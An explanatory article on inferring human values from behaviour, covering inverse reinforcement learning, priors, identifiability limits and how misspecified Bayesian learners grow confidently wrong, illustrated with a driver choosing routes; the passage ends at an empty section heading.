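# Overconfidence in learned models of human values when the true values lie outside the assumed structure

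## What a value learner assumes before it sees any data

Value learning means inferring what a person wants from what they do. A computer system records how someone drives, or which of two answers they prefer, and infers a reward function, which gives each outcome or action a number, with higher numbers for what the person values more. The system can then use the reward function in situations where nobody has shown it what to do. Engineers use the method to recommend driving routes, teach robots household tasks and shape the behaviour of language models.

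To infer values from behaviour, a system must start with assumptions about which values are possible, which are likely, and how values lead to behaviour. More data bring the system closer to the truth if these assumptions are roughly right, but can make it more certain of a wrong answer if they exclude the truth.

### Why infer values rather than write them down

A designer could instead write the reward function by hand. This is easy for a board game, where the only aim is to win. Most everyday tasks mix several aims, and people are bad at saying how much of one they would give up for another. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave driving as their example of a task where these trade-offs are hard to write down. Few drivers could say how many extra minutes they would spend to take a quiet street, but a month of their trips would give a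 fair idea. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, similarly explains the use of human feedback in AI by saying that people often cannot express their preferences and that simple signals of preference can stand in for a full description.

The formal problem dates from 1998, when the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked how to determine the reward function an agent is optimizing from measurements of its behaviour and a model of its environment. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, supplied the first algorithms. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Ng and Russell found that a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, and they used rules of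 thumb to pick one. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead gave each candidate a probability. Most of the mathematics below follows their version.

Language models brought the idea to many more people. In the basic recipe that Lambert describes, developers first train a model to respond to users' questions. They then collect human judgements of its answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its answers high scores. This procedure was central to the first release of ChatGPT and is now one part of a longer training process.

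### What the learner observes

Three kinds of data recur in this literature. In a demonstration, a person performs the task while the learner watches. In a pairwise comparison, the person picks the better of two options. In a correction, the person intervenes while the system is acting, for instance by pushing a robot's arm away from a vase.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula can cover comparisons, demonstrations and corrections if the learner treats each as a choice from a set of options. For a comparison, the set is the two options shown. For a demonstration, it is every path the person could have taken. For a correction, it is every push the person could have given, and the learner must also work out what path each push would have led to. The size of the set affects how much the learner can infer from one observation. In the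 paper's illustration, a robot crosses a small grid with a rug in it, and the unknown values concern walking on the rug, dirtying it and reaching a goal. One comparison between two paths rules out the reward functions that favour walking on the rug, but it gives no information about the goal because both paths end there. A demonstration is a choice over every other path, including those that never reach the goal, so it also rules out reward functions on which reaching the goal is bad.

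Choices between driving routes are a convenient and realistic example. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fitted a reward function to over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes the technique at global scale and reports a 16 to 24% improvement in route quality.

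A much smaller case is enough to show the workings. A learner wants to know how much a driver cares about speed and about quiet. It scores every route from 0 to 5 on each, with a high score for quiet meaning little noise. It then sees which of two routes the driver takes. The main road scores 4 for speed and 1 for quiet. The back street scores 2 for speed and 3 for quiet. The learner assumes that the driver's reward for a route is a weighted average:

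r(route) = w × speed + (1 − w) × quiet

The learner does not know w, the weight the driver puts on speed. To keep the arithmetic short, we let the learner consider only three values: 0.8 (a driver who mostly wants speed), 0.5 (a driver who weighs speed and quiet equally) and 0.2 (a driver who mostly wants quiet).

### From one choice to a probability for each reward function

The learner now needs a rule that connects values to choices. It could assume that people always take the option with the highest reward, but then a single slip would rule out the correct answer for good. The usual assumption is milder. A noisily rational person chooses better options more often, and the probability of an option grows exponentially with its reward. If r is the reward function and c is the option chosen from a set, then

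P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The number β measures how reliable the person's choices are. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the person comes close to always picking the best option. Some papers, among them Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, use the symbol for the reciprocal quantity, so that their large values mean random behaviour.

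With only two options, A and B, the rule simplifies. Dividing top and bottom by exp(β · r(A)) leaves

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B))))

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that gives 50% when the two rewards are equal and approaches 100% as A's reward grows relative to the other. With β absorbed into the rewards, it becomes the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, call it the dominant approach to learning from comparisons and list language model training among its recent uses. They also warn that real data may not fit it.

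The other ingredient is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

P(r | c) = P(c | r) · P(r) / Σ P(c | r′) · P(r′)

Here P(r) is the prior, the probability the learner gives to a reward function before the observation, and P(r | c) is the posterior, its probability afterwards. The denominator sums over all the reward functions under consideration so that the posteriors add up to one.

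Suppose that the three weights start out equally probable, that β is 1, and that the driver takes the back street. For a driver who mostly wants speed, the main road is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4 and the back street 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2. The back street is 1.2 behind, so such a driver would take it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(1.2)), or about 0.23. For the driver who weighs speed and quiet equally, both routes are worth 2.5 and the probability is 0.5. For the driver who mostly wants quiet, the back street is 1.2 ahead and the probability is 0.77. The rest is multiplication (figures rounded):

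| Weight on speed | Prior | Probability of taking the back street | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.333 | 0.231 | 0.077 | 0.154 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.769 | 0.256 | 0.512 |

One trip has raised the probability of the quiet-loving hypothesis from a third to about a half. The size of the increase depends on β. With β = 3, the same trip would raise the probability to 65%, because a reliable driver's choice is stronger evidence. With β = 0, the probability would not change.

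Ramachandran and Amir proved that a system with a probability for each possible answer earns the most reward, on average over the posterior, by acting as if the average reward function were the true one. In the example, the average weight on speed across the three answers is now about 0.39, so the system would recommend the back street next time.

### Where the structure enters

Every step of that calculation used an assumption that the learner did not get from the driver. These assumptions appear in three places, and an error has different consequences in each.

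The hypothesis space is the set of reward functions that the learner can consider. In the example, it contains three reward functions, which concern only speed and quiet. None of them can represent the values of a driver who avoids the back street at night because it is unlit. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who keeps pushing a household robot's arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table. The robot's reward functions contain no term for distance to the table, so it cannot interpret the pushes correctly.

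Larger models can also leave out things people value. Ziebart and colleagues described each route by 22 features covering road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. They assumed that drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel and other factors, yet none of the 22 features measures safety or stress directly, and none measures noise. If a taxi driver preferred quiet routes, the model could represent that only as a preference for something it did measure, such as small roads. The model was still useful. On trips held back for testing, its predicted route shared an average of 79% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72% for a simple prediction of the fastest route.

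The prior sets how much weight each reward function in the hypothesis space gets at the start. Ramachandran and Amir suggest different priors for different problems. A uniform prior suits a designer who knows nothing about the rewards, while others favour reward functions in which most situations hardly matter, or in which a few goals matter a great deal. Suppose the makers of a navigation app think only of commuters, and give 80% to the speed-loving hypothesis, 15% to the equal weighting and 5% to the quiet-loving one. A driver with a sleeping baby in the car then uses the app. After one trip down the back street, the speed-loving hypothesis is still the most probable, at 62%. After three such trips, the quiet-loving one is, at 44%. The bad prior led to a few poor recommendations before the data corrected it.

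The behavioural model is the assumed rule by which values produce choices. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) stresses that no reward function can be inferred from behaviour without such a model. In the example, the model is the noisily rational rule with β = 1, together with an assumption about which options the person considered. Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner can get this set of options wrong when it has to guess. A driver who loves quiet but has never heard of the back street will take the main road every day, and the learner will count each trip as evidence that she loves speed. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the person's way of choosing stays the same over time, which would not hold for someone who is still learning the roads.

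Even two versions of noisy rationality can give different probabilities for the same choices. Ziebart and colleagues consider three equally good routes between two points, where one branches off at the first junction and the other two divide later. If the driver chooses among whole routes, each has probability one third. If the driver chooses separately at each junction, as in Ramachandran and Amir's model, the probabilities are a half, a quarter and a quarter. A learner that assumes the junction-by-junction rule would therefore infer that a driver who uses the three routes equally often prefers the two that divide later.

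*How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, a post on an online forum, argues that discussions of value learning are wrong to focus on the prior, as they often do. It says a prior over preferences is of little use without a "bridging law", a behavioural model that connects preferences to observations, and that choosing this law is almost the whole problem. That may be an overstatement, since a perfect bridging law would not help a robot that has no concept of a table. But the post is right that the behavioural model deserves separate scrutiny. Milli and colleagues test the two sources of error separately, giving a simulated robot the wrong list of features in one analysis and the wrong level of human reliability in another.

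### Misspecification, underdetermination and overconfidence

A learner is misspecified when the pairs of reward function and way of choosing that it considers do not include the true pair. The fault can lie in the hypothesis space (the unlit street, the table) or in the behavioural model (the driver who has never heard of the back street). A learner whose prior gives the true pair a low but positive weight has made a poor guess but is not misspecified.

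Underdetermination is a different problem, in which several reward functions in the hypothesis space explain the data equally well. It can arise even when every assumption is correct. Suppose the driver only ever picks between a motorway that scores 4 for both speed and quiet and a high street that scores 2 for both. The motorway is ahead by exactly 2 whatever the weight on speed, so the three hypotheses agree on the probability of each choice, and after a thousand trips the posterior is still the prior. A single choice between the main road and the back street would help, but in some cases no further choices can. For example, Pukdee and colleagues note that adding a constant to every score in the Bradley-Terry model changes none of its predictions. This ambiguity is harmless because it doesn't change how the options rank, but others matter, and there are proofs that behaviour alone cannot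 settle what a person values.

A learner is overconfident when it gives its conclusions more probability than their real chance of being right. Overconfidence differs from misspecification, which concerns the learner's assumptions rather than its conclusions. For example, a learner is overconfident if only six in ten of the conclusions to which it gives 90% probability are true. If it were well calibrated, nine in ten would be true.

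The three are easy to confuse because they often occur together, but each can occur alone. In the motorway example, an underdetermined learner that reports its unchanged prior is accurate, because it has learned nothing. It becomes overconfident if it picks one of the three weights and discards the others. A misspecified learner may or may not be overconfident. Milli and colleagues think a robot's model of something as complex as human preferences will almost certainly be wrong somewhere. If they are right, misspecification is the normal condition of a value learner. The harm it does varies, and so does whether the learner's probabilities show any sign of it.

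### Why a prior of zero is final

Under Bayes' rule, the posterior of a reward function is its prior times a number that depends on the data, so a reward function with a prior of zero always has a posterior of zero. Suppose the designer of the route learner gives the quiet-loving hypothesis a prior of zero and splits the probability evenly between the other two. When the driver takes the back street, the quiet-loving hypothesis gets a new weight of 0.77 × 0 = 0. Its weight will still be 0 after a million such trips, and the other two hypotheses will still share all of the probability.

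By contrast, data can overcome a very small prior. If the designer gives the quiet-loving hypothesis one chance in a thousand and again splits the rest evenly, each trip down the back street raises its odds relative to the equal weighting by a factor of about 1.54. Fifteen such trips in a row make it the most probable of the three. Milli and colleagues rely on the general form of this result. In their setting, the learner's estimate converges on the true values as observations accumulate, provided that the prior puts some weight on those values and the behavioural model is correct.

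Designers seldom set a probability to zero explicitly, but they do so in effect whenever they leave out a feature. A learner that considers only reward functions based on speed and quiet gives zero probability to every reward function in which street lighting matters. Bobu and colleagues make this point about robots that carefully track their own uncertainty. Such a robot estimates which of its hypotheses is correct but does not check whether any of them is.

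The arithmetic does not signal a problem either. Bayes' rule breaks down only if every hypothesis under consideration gives the data a probability of zero, because the denominator is then zero. This cannot happen under the noisily rational rule, since every option has some chance of being picked at any finite β. Even the strangest run of trips therefore has a small positive probability, and the formula divides by it and returns probabilities that add up to one.

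## What a few observations leave open, and how the prior fills the gap

A learner can find a person's true values only if its prior gives them some weight. It also needs enough data that distinguish those values from the other candidates. Without such data, it still reports a probability for each candidate, but those probabilities come mostly or entirely from the prior.

### A thousand trips that change nothing

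The learner could infer nothing about the driver's weights from the choice between the motorway and the high street, because the faster road was also the quieter one. An uneven prior matters more in such a case. Suppose that all the driver's choices are of this kind, and that the learner's designer assigns a prior probability of 90% to "likes speed" (a weight of 0.8 on speed) and 10% to "likes quiet" (a weight of 0.2). The driver then makes a thousand choices and usually takes the fast, quiet route.

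Each choice multiplies the odds by the ratio of its probabilities under the two hypotheses, which here is always 1:

posterior odds = (0.9 / 0.1) × 1^1000 = 9

The learner's probabilities remain at 90% to 10%. The trips are good evidence that the driver does not choose at random, but they don't indicate which of the two qualities she wants.

This matters when she moves to a part of town with a fast, noisy main road and a slow, quiet back street. The learner's average weight on speed is 0.74, so it recommends the main road. A learner with the opposite prior, 10% to 90%, would recommend the back street after watching the same trips.

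Whether the 90% is overconfident depends on where it came from. If a survey found that nine in ten local drivers prefer speed, it is a fair estimate for a driver picked at random. If the designer guessed, the thousand trips could not have corrected the guess, although a user who hears "90%, based on a thousand trips" will probably assume otherwise. By contrast, with β = 1, a single trip down the back street would lower the probability of "likes speed" from 90% to 73%, and a second would lower it to 45%.

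*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post on an online forum, states the general rule that if two theories make the same predictions, no data will ever change their relative probability. The post adds that this doesn't harm someone who only wants predictions, since either theory will do. A value learner is worse off because it has to act on one of them.

### Ten considerations and four answers

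In the second example, enough data would identify the driver's values, but the learner has too little. Suppose any combination of ten considerations (speed, quiet, street lighting, tolls and so on) might matter to a driver. That makes 2^10 = 1,024 possible value models, including the one in which nothing matters. The learner can ask yes/no questions, which the driver always answers correctly. Each answer can at best halve the number of remaining models, so in the worst case the learner needs ten answers.

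A designer could reduce the number of answers needed by assuming that exactly one consideration matters, which leaves ten models. Finding the right one then takes four answers, since three can separate only eight models. The reduction grows with the number of considerations. With twenty, the full list has over a million models and needs twenty answers, while the short list needs five. But in the original case, the assumption rules out 1,014 of the 1,024 models before the driver has answered anything.

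Now suppose the driver cares about both speed and street lighting. The learner first asks whether any of five considerations, including speed, matters to her. She says yes, and the learner discards the other five, including lighting. Three more answers narrow the five to speed. The learner is now certain that only speed matters. All her answers were true, and none contradicts this conclusion.

The same four answers support very different conclusions under other priors. They establish only that speed matters, which is true in 512 of the 1,024 models. A learner that began with equal weight on all 1,024 would therefore give "only speed matters" a probability of 1 in 512, or 0.2%. A third learner might give 99% of its prior to the ten one-consideration models and spread the last 1% over the rest, in which case it would give "only speed matters" a probability of 95%. This learner's prior reflects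 the designer's hunch, but one more question, about lighting, would correct it.

Both learners include the true values among the possibilities they consider, and both apply Bayes' rule correctly. They arrive at 0.2% and 95% only because they started with different assumptions. Giving every model equal weight is also an assumption, so a designer can't avoid the choice that way. If drivers usually do care about just one thing, the equal-weight learner will waste most of its questions.

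### What no amount of behaviour can separate

Better questions would resolve the ambiguity in both examples. In other cases, even unlimited data of a given type fit several reward functions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this partial identifiability. They treat a behavioural model as a function f that takes a reward function and returns a policy, which is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ produce the same behaviour, so no amount of behavioural data can distinguish them. A learner can find the group of reward functions that produce the observed policy, but it can't tell which of them is the true one. It could still report the whole group.

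How large the groups are depends on the behavioural model. Skalse and Abate analyse the three that most algorithms use:

- Under optimality, the person always takes a best action.
- Under Boltzmann rationality, the person is noisily rational at each step of a task.
- Under maximal causal entropy, the person seeks reward but also gains something from keeping her choices varied. Skalse and Abate suggest that this could describe someone with limited powers of planning, who may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster journey that depends on making every connection.

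The route example shows the difference between the first two. With a weight of w on speed, the back street beats the main road by 2 − 4w. An optimal driver takes the back street every time if w is anything below 0.5, so her choices between these two roads cannot separate a weight of 0.49 from a weight of 0. A noisily rational driver gives away more, because the frequency of her choices depends on the size of the gap. If p is the share of trips on which she takes the back street, then

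log(p / (1 − p)) = β × (2 − 4w)

With β = 1 and p = 77%, the only solution is w = 0.2, but the learner has to know β to find it. A driver with β = 3 and w = 0.4 also takes the back street on 77% of trips, so a careful driver with a slight taste for quiet looks just like a careless one with a strong taste for it. Choices between other pairs of roads would distinguish the two drivers, because the weights in this example must add up to one. If rewards could have any scale, no choices could determine β, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The entropy model gives the same answers as noisy rationality in a single choice like this, and differs only when one choice leads to another.

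Tasks with several steps add further ambiguities, which all three models share. One comes from moving rewards between stages. Suppose a reward function adds a bonus when the driver reaches a junction and subtracts the same amount when she leaves it. If early and late rewards count equally, the total for every complete route stays the same, and so does her behaviour.

Another ambiguity arises when an action's outcome depends on chance. Skalse and Abate point out that a reward that depends on the outcome can be replaced by its average over the possible outcomes, but that the two are equivalent only while the odds of those outcomes stay the same. Suppose a lorry blocks the back street one day in ten. One driver loses 5 points of reward when the lorry blocks her way, while another dislikes the street itself and loses 0.5 points on every trip. Both lose 0.5 on average, so they choose alike. If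 the lorry starts to block the street every other day, the first driver's average loss rises to 2.5 and the second's stays at 0.5. If both would prefer the back street by 1.2 before counting these losses, the first now takes the main road and the second still takes the back street.

Skalse and Abate show that the ambiguity is harmless under all three models if the system uses the learned reward function in the environment where it learned it, but that nobody can guarantee good results in a new environment. This is a serious limit because the usual reason for learning values instead of copying behaviour is to handle new situations. Reprocessing the same data does not reduce the ambiguity, because anything computed from an ambiguous source is at least as ambiguous. Data from several environments can reduce it, as earlier work that they review found for the entropy model. These results assume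 that f correctly describes how the person chooses, and a wrong f adds further errors.

Behaviour can also leave an observer unsure what an agent believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how each affects patients. Two different models of the disease fit everything the system has seen. If doctors then add a drug that fixes patients' blood pressure, one model predicts average outcomes of 0.2 for the first treatment and 0.8 for the second, while the other predicts 0.8 and 0.4. An observer who knows the system's goal but not which model it uses cannot say which treatment it will choose. Its behaviour narrows the possibilities, but not enough to rule out either treatment.

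### Why simplicity does not find the right values

So far the learner has known, or nearly known, how the person turns values into choices. But people have systematic biases, and a learner that allows for unknown biases faces much more ambiguity. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. Most people would say she misjudged the work. But a learner that attributes the missed deadline to a weakness for short-term pleasures could conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing.

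Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several explanations for the same data, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this rule does not work for values. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, whatever procedure turns R into behaviour, biases included. They assume the learner is given what the person would do in every situation and must split that behaviour into p and R.

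Behaviour alone places no restriction on R, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and outputs the observed behaviour. A driver who takes the back street may love quiet, love noise, or want only to save petrol, if she would take that street whatever she wanted. If a system has to serve her without knowing which is true, choosing cautiously cannot rule out a large loss. Whatever the system does, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible loss.

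Many results of this kind disappear once the learner prefers simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Three absurd pairs turn out to be very simple:

| How the person decides | What the person values | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores all values and produces the observed behaviour | Nothing | She acts from pure habit |
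| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action she in fact takes, 0 for others | She loves everything she does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action she in fact takes, 0 for others | She hates everything she does, and does it for that reason |

A short program can build each of these three absurd pairs from a description of the behaviour, so they are hardly more complex than the behaviour itself. Running the planner on the reward function from any pair that fits the behaviour reproduces it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The three absurd pairs are therefore among the simplest explanations available.

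The argument also applies to sensible pairs. If the sign of every reward is reversed and the planner seeks the worst outcome instead of the best, the behaviour is the same and the description is only a few symbols longer. Under noisy rationality, this follows from exp(β × r) = exp((−β) × (−r)). A driver who loves quiet and chooses well behaves just like one who hates quiet and chooses badly, and a prior that favours simplicity barely distinguishes them.

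The last premise is that the true pair is more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and give qualitative reasons for it. A realistic planner has to include how strong each bias is in each situation, and why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements of what counts as rational also differ between cultures, between individuals and within one person over time, so they contain information that is missing from the behaviour. Thousands of years of work on human rationality have not produced a simple rule for separating values from biases.

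The conclusion that simplicity favours the wrong answer depends on this conjecture. But even if the true pair were as simple as the absurd pairs and the reversed pair, they would remain close competitors, so simplicity still could not be trusted to find the right answer. One technical gap is that the length of a program depends on the programming language, so someone could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest description. To do so, however, they would already have to know the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity, such as one that counts a program's running time, and find that they don't solve the problem.

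### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people can't have learned to do this from behaviour alone, so they must share some assumptions about what people tend to value and what reasonable behaviour looks like. The paper calls these normative assumptions and suggests building a minimal set of them into the learner. The route learner already has one, because it takes β to be positive and so rules out a driver who seeks out what she dislikes. *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* makes the same point in Bayesian terms. The learner needs a joint prior over values and ways of choosing, which is essentially the set of assumptions that the Occam's razor result makes necessary.

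Evidence from inside the agent might also help identify its aims. In the paper's example, Alice holds strong cards at poker and must decide whether to call. If she wants money, she should call because she will probably win. If she wants to flatter her opponent by losing to him, she should call only if she thinks he will win, as his confident manner suggests he might. Calling is therefore consistent with both aims, but a programmer who could read Alice's decision procedure would see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from his behaviour. This works only if the programmer correctly interprets the parts of the procedure, which is far harder for a brain than for a labelled program.

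Shah and colleagues tested whether a learner can infer biases from data, given a modest normative assumption. They built simulated people who moved around a 14-by-14 grid with seven squares containing rewards or penalties. Six planned in different ways: one optimally, one only a few steps ahead, two with a bias toward nearby rewards, and two that misjudged the risk of slipping off course. Six more were noisy versions of the first six. The learner used a neural network to imitate the planner, on the assumption that each person's biases were the same in every grid.

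The researchers tested two versions of the learner, which added different assumptions. They gave one version the rewards for 7,000 examples, and it learned the person's planner from those before inferring the rewards in 1,000 others. The other version got no rewards but started from a network trained to plan optimally, on the assumption that people are roughly competent. The researchers then planned optimally with each inferred reward function and measured how much of the maximum true reward the plans earned.

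| Learner | Average over all 12 (%) | Optimal person (%) | Noisily rational person (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimality | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Network, assumes noisy rationality | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Network, learns biases from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Network, learns biases from a competent start | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Network, learns biases with neither aid | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
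| Exact planner, assumes optimality | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

On average, learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using a neural network instead of an exact planner was much larger than this benefit. Their figures support that for the people without noise, for whom the exact planner earned between 87.5% and 98.9%. With noisy people, it sometimes failed almost completely, and on average it earned much less than both learners that inferred biases. A fairer test would have included an exact planner that assumed noise.

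The fifth row is the most relevant to the Occam's razor argument. Without known rewards or a competent start, the learner earned almost no reward, yet it was the best at predicting behaviour. When the researchers moved the walls in the grids, it predicted 72% of the optimal person's moves, compared with 64% for the next best learner. Accurate prediction therefore did not show that the learner had found the right values. The experiment used only simulated people on simple tasks, and it assumed biases stay the same across tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption.

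### Watching a person who is still learning

A driver who has just moved to a city does not yet know which roads are quiet. Her early choices reflect her ignorance as well as her values, so an observer who treats them as settled preferences will misread them. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer in such cases. In their model, the person receives a reward after each action and adjusts what she does. The observer sees the actions but never the rewards, and what the observer can infer depends on how the person learns.

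The first possibility is that she is a no-regret learner. Regret is the difference between the reward she would have earned by taking the best action from the start and the reward she actually earned. A no-regret learner may make many mistakes, but her average regret per step shrinks towards zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can then do well at finding her best action by assuming that she most likes whatever she did last. Over any period, an observer who acts on that assumption has at most 1 more unit of regret than she does, on a scale where the rewards of the best and worst actions differ by 1.

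They also prove that the observer cannot, in general, learn anything more. Consider a driver who takes the back street every day. She has no regret if she loves the back street and cares nothing for the other roads, or if she likes all roads equally. No method can tell these cases apart, so in at least one of them the observer's error stays large however long it watches. This matters in practice when roadworks close the back street, because the observer cannot tell which road she would like next best.

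The observer has a better chance of learning the rewards if the person is noisily rational about her current estimate of each reward, and that estimate becomes accurate over time. She then still takes inferior roads occasionally, and takes the better ones among them more often. The observer can count how often she takes each road and use the noisily rational formula to infer the rewards. Her uninformed early trips distort the count, but they make up a shrinking share of it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error in the inferred rewards shrinks towards zero if she learns fast enough and continues to try every option. They prove a similar result for tasks with several steps, where errors count for less in situations she rarely meets. They only conjecture that an observer can also match her choice probabilities at a comparable rate.

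The positive result requires the observer to know β, and the guarantee weakens when some options are rarely chosen. Suppose the driver prefers the back street by 1.2. With β = 1, she takes the main road on 23% of trips, and the observer can soon estimate the gap. With β = 10, she takes it about once in 163,000 trips, and the observer may never see it happen. A person who makes fewer mistakes can therefore be harder to learn from. Systematic errors can be informative too. In a grid example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person steps away from a hole whichever reward she prefers, while an over-optimistic person risks falling in and heads for the larger reward. Only the optimist's choice shows which reward she prefers.

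## How a Bayesian learner becomes certain of a wrong answer

A learner's probabilities come from its prior when the data cannot separate the candidate values. If the data can separate the candidates but all of them are wrong, the learner grows more certain of one as data accumulate, and sometimes chance alone determines which one.

### A driver who fits neither hypothesis

Suppose the learner allows for only two kinds of driver and starts out treating them as equally likely. One loves quiet and takes the back street on 80% of trips, and the other loves speed and takes it on 20%. These drivers have the weights of 0.2 and 0.8 on speed from the earlier example, with β raised to about 1.16 to give round percentages. The real driver weighs speed and quiet equally, which the learner's model doesn't allow for, and takes each road half the time.

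Each trip down the back street multiplies the odds in favour of "loves quiet" by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each trip down the main road divides them by 4. After n trips, k of them down the back street,

odds = 4^k / 4^(n − k) = 4^(2k − n)

If she takes the back street on 55 trips out of 100, the odds are 4^10, or just over a million to one. A driver who is equally likely to take either road will produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, in about 37% of samples of 100 trips. In half of those cases, the split favors the other road, and the learner is at least as sure that she loves speed.

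More trips make this worse. The exponent, 2k − n, follows a random walk, moving up or down by one with each trip, so its typical distance from zero grows with the square root of n. That distance is 10 after 100 trips and 100 after 10,000, at which point odds of 4^100 to one are typical. The learner gives each hypothesis a probability above 1% only if the two roads' totals differ by three trips or fewer, which happens in 24% of samples of 100 trips and 2.4% of samples of 10,000.

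This example is a version of one in Yang and Zhu's *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018), where a fair coin is tossed and the two hypotheses are that it lands heads 40% or 60% of the time. Those hypotheses are closer together than the ones here, so the learner takes longer to become certain. Both still have a posterior probability above 1% in 27% of samples after 1,000 tosses, but in fewer than 1% of samples after a million. In the limit, one hypothesis always gets all the probability, and each does so in half of samples. Yang and Zhu show that this happens when two hypotheses are equally wrong and still make different predictions when each is fitted as well as possible to the data. If their best predictions are the same, the posterior can vary at random from sample to sample without going to extremes.

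If two navigation apps each record a different 100 trips by the same driver, there is a 7% chance that they reach opposite conclusions, each at odds of a million to one or more. Neither app will have made an arithmetic error, and only a separate check of absolute fit would show that both hypotheses predict badly. If the apps had also considered the hypothesis that the driver takes each road half the time, 55 trips in 100 on the quiet road would have favoured it over "loves quiet" by nearly five million to one.

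### When one wrong hypothesis is closer

A driver who takes the back street on 60% of trips also fits neither hypothesis, but she is closer to "loves quiet". On average, 2k − n is now 0.2n, so the expected logarithm of the odds is 0.2n × ln 4, or about 0.277n. At 50 trips, this corresponds to odds of about a million to one. By chance, about 6% of samples of 50 trips still favour "loves speed". But the average grows in proportion to n, while the chance variation grows only in proportion to the square root of n, so the odds eventually favour the closer hypothesis.

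The relevant kind of closeness is KL divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution predicts data drawn from another. If the driver takes the back street on a share p of trips and a hypothesis predicts a share q, then

KL = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The result is zero when q equals p and rises as the predictions get worse. For each trip, the log-odds change by the logarithm of the ratio between the two hypotheses' predictions. Averaged over the driver's real choices, that change equals the difference between their KL divergences:

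| Real share of trips on the back street | KL of "loves quiet" | KL of "loves speed" | Average change in log-odds per trip | Trips until expected odds reach a million to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0 | Never |
| 55% | 0.159 | 0.297 | 0.139 | 100 |
| 60% | 0.105 | 0.382 | 0.277 | 50 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.832 | 0.832 | 17 |

Only the difference between the divergences affects the odds. A learner whose best hypothesis predicts badly can therefore become as certain as one whose best hypothesis is exactly right, though it needs more trips to do so.

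The same thing happens in much larger hypothesis spaces. R. H. Berk published an early version of this result in 1966, and Kleijn and van der Vaart proved a general version in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006). They assume that the observations are independent draws from a single distribution, which may lie outside the model. As observations accumulate, the posterior concentrates ever more tightly around the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from that distribution. This requires the prior to put enough weight near the closest hypothesis, and the hypothesis space not to be too complex in a technical sense. The closest hypothesis's divergence from the true distribution must be finite but need not be small.

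Kleijn and van der Vaart did not find it surprising that the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest KL divergence. The posterior favours hypotheses that give the data a high probability, and in a large sample those are the same ones. The harder question was how fast this happens. They also extend the theorem to cases where several hypotheses are equally close, as with the driver who uses both roads equally. The posterior then concentrates on the closest hypotheses as a group, but it may still put nearly all its weight on one of them by chance.

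### What the width of the posterior measures

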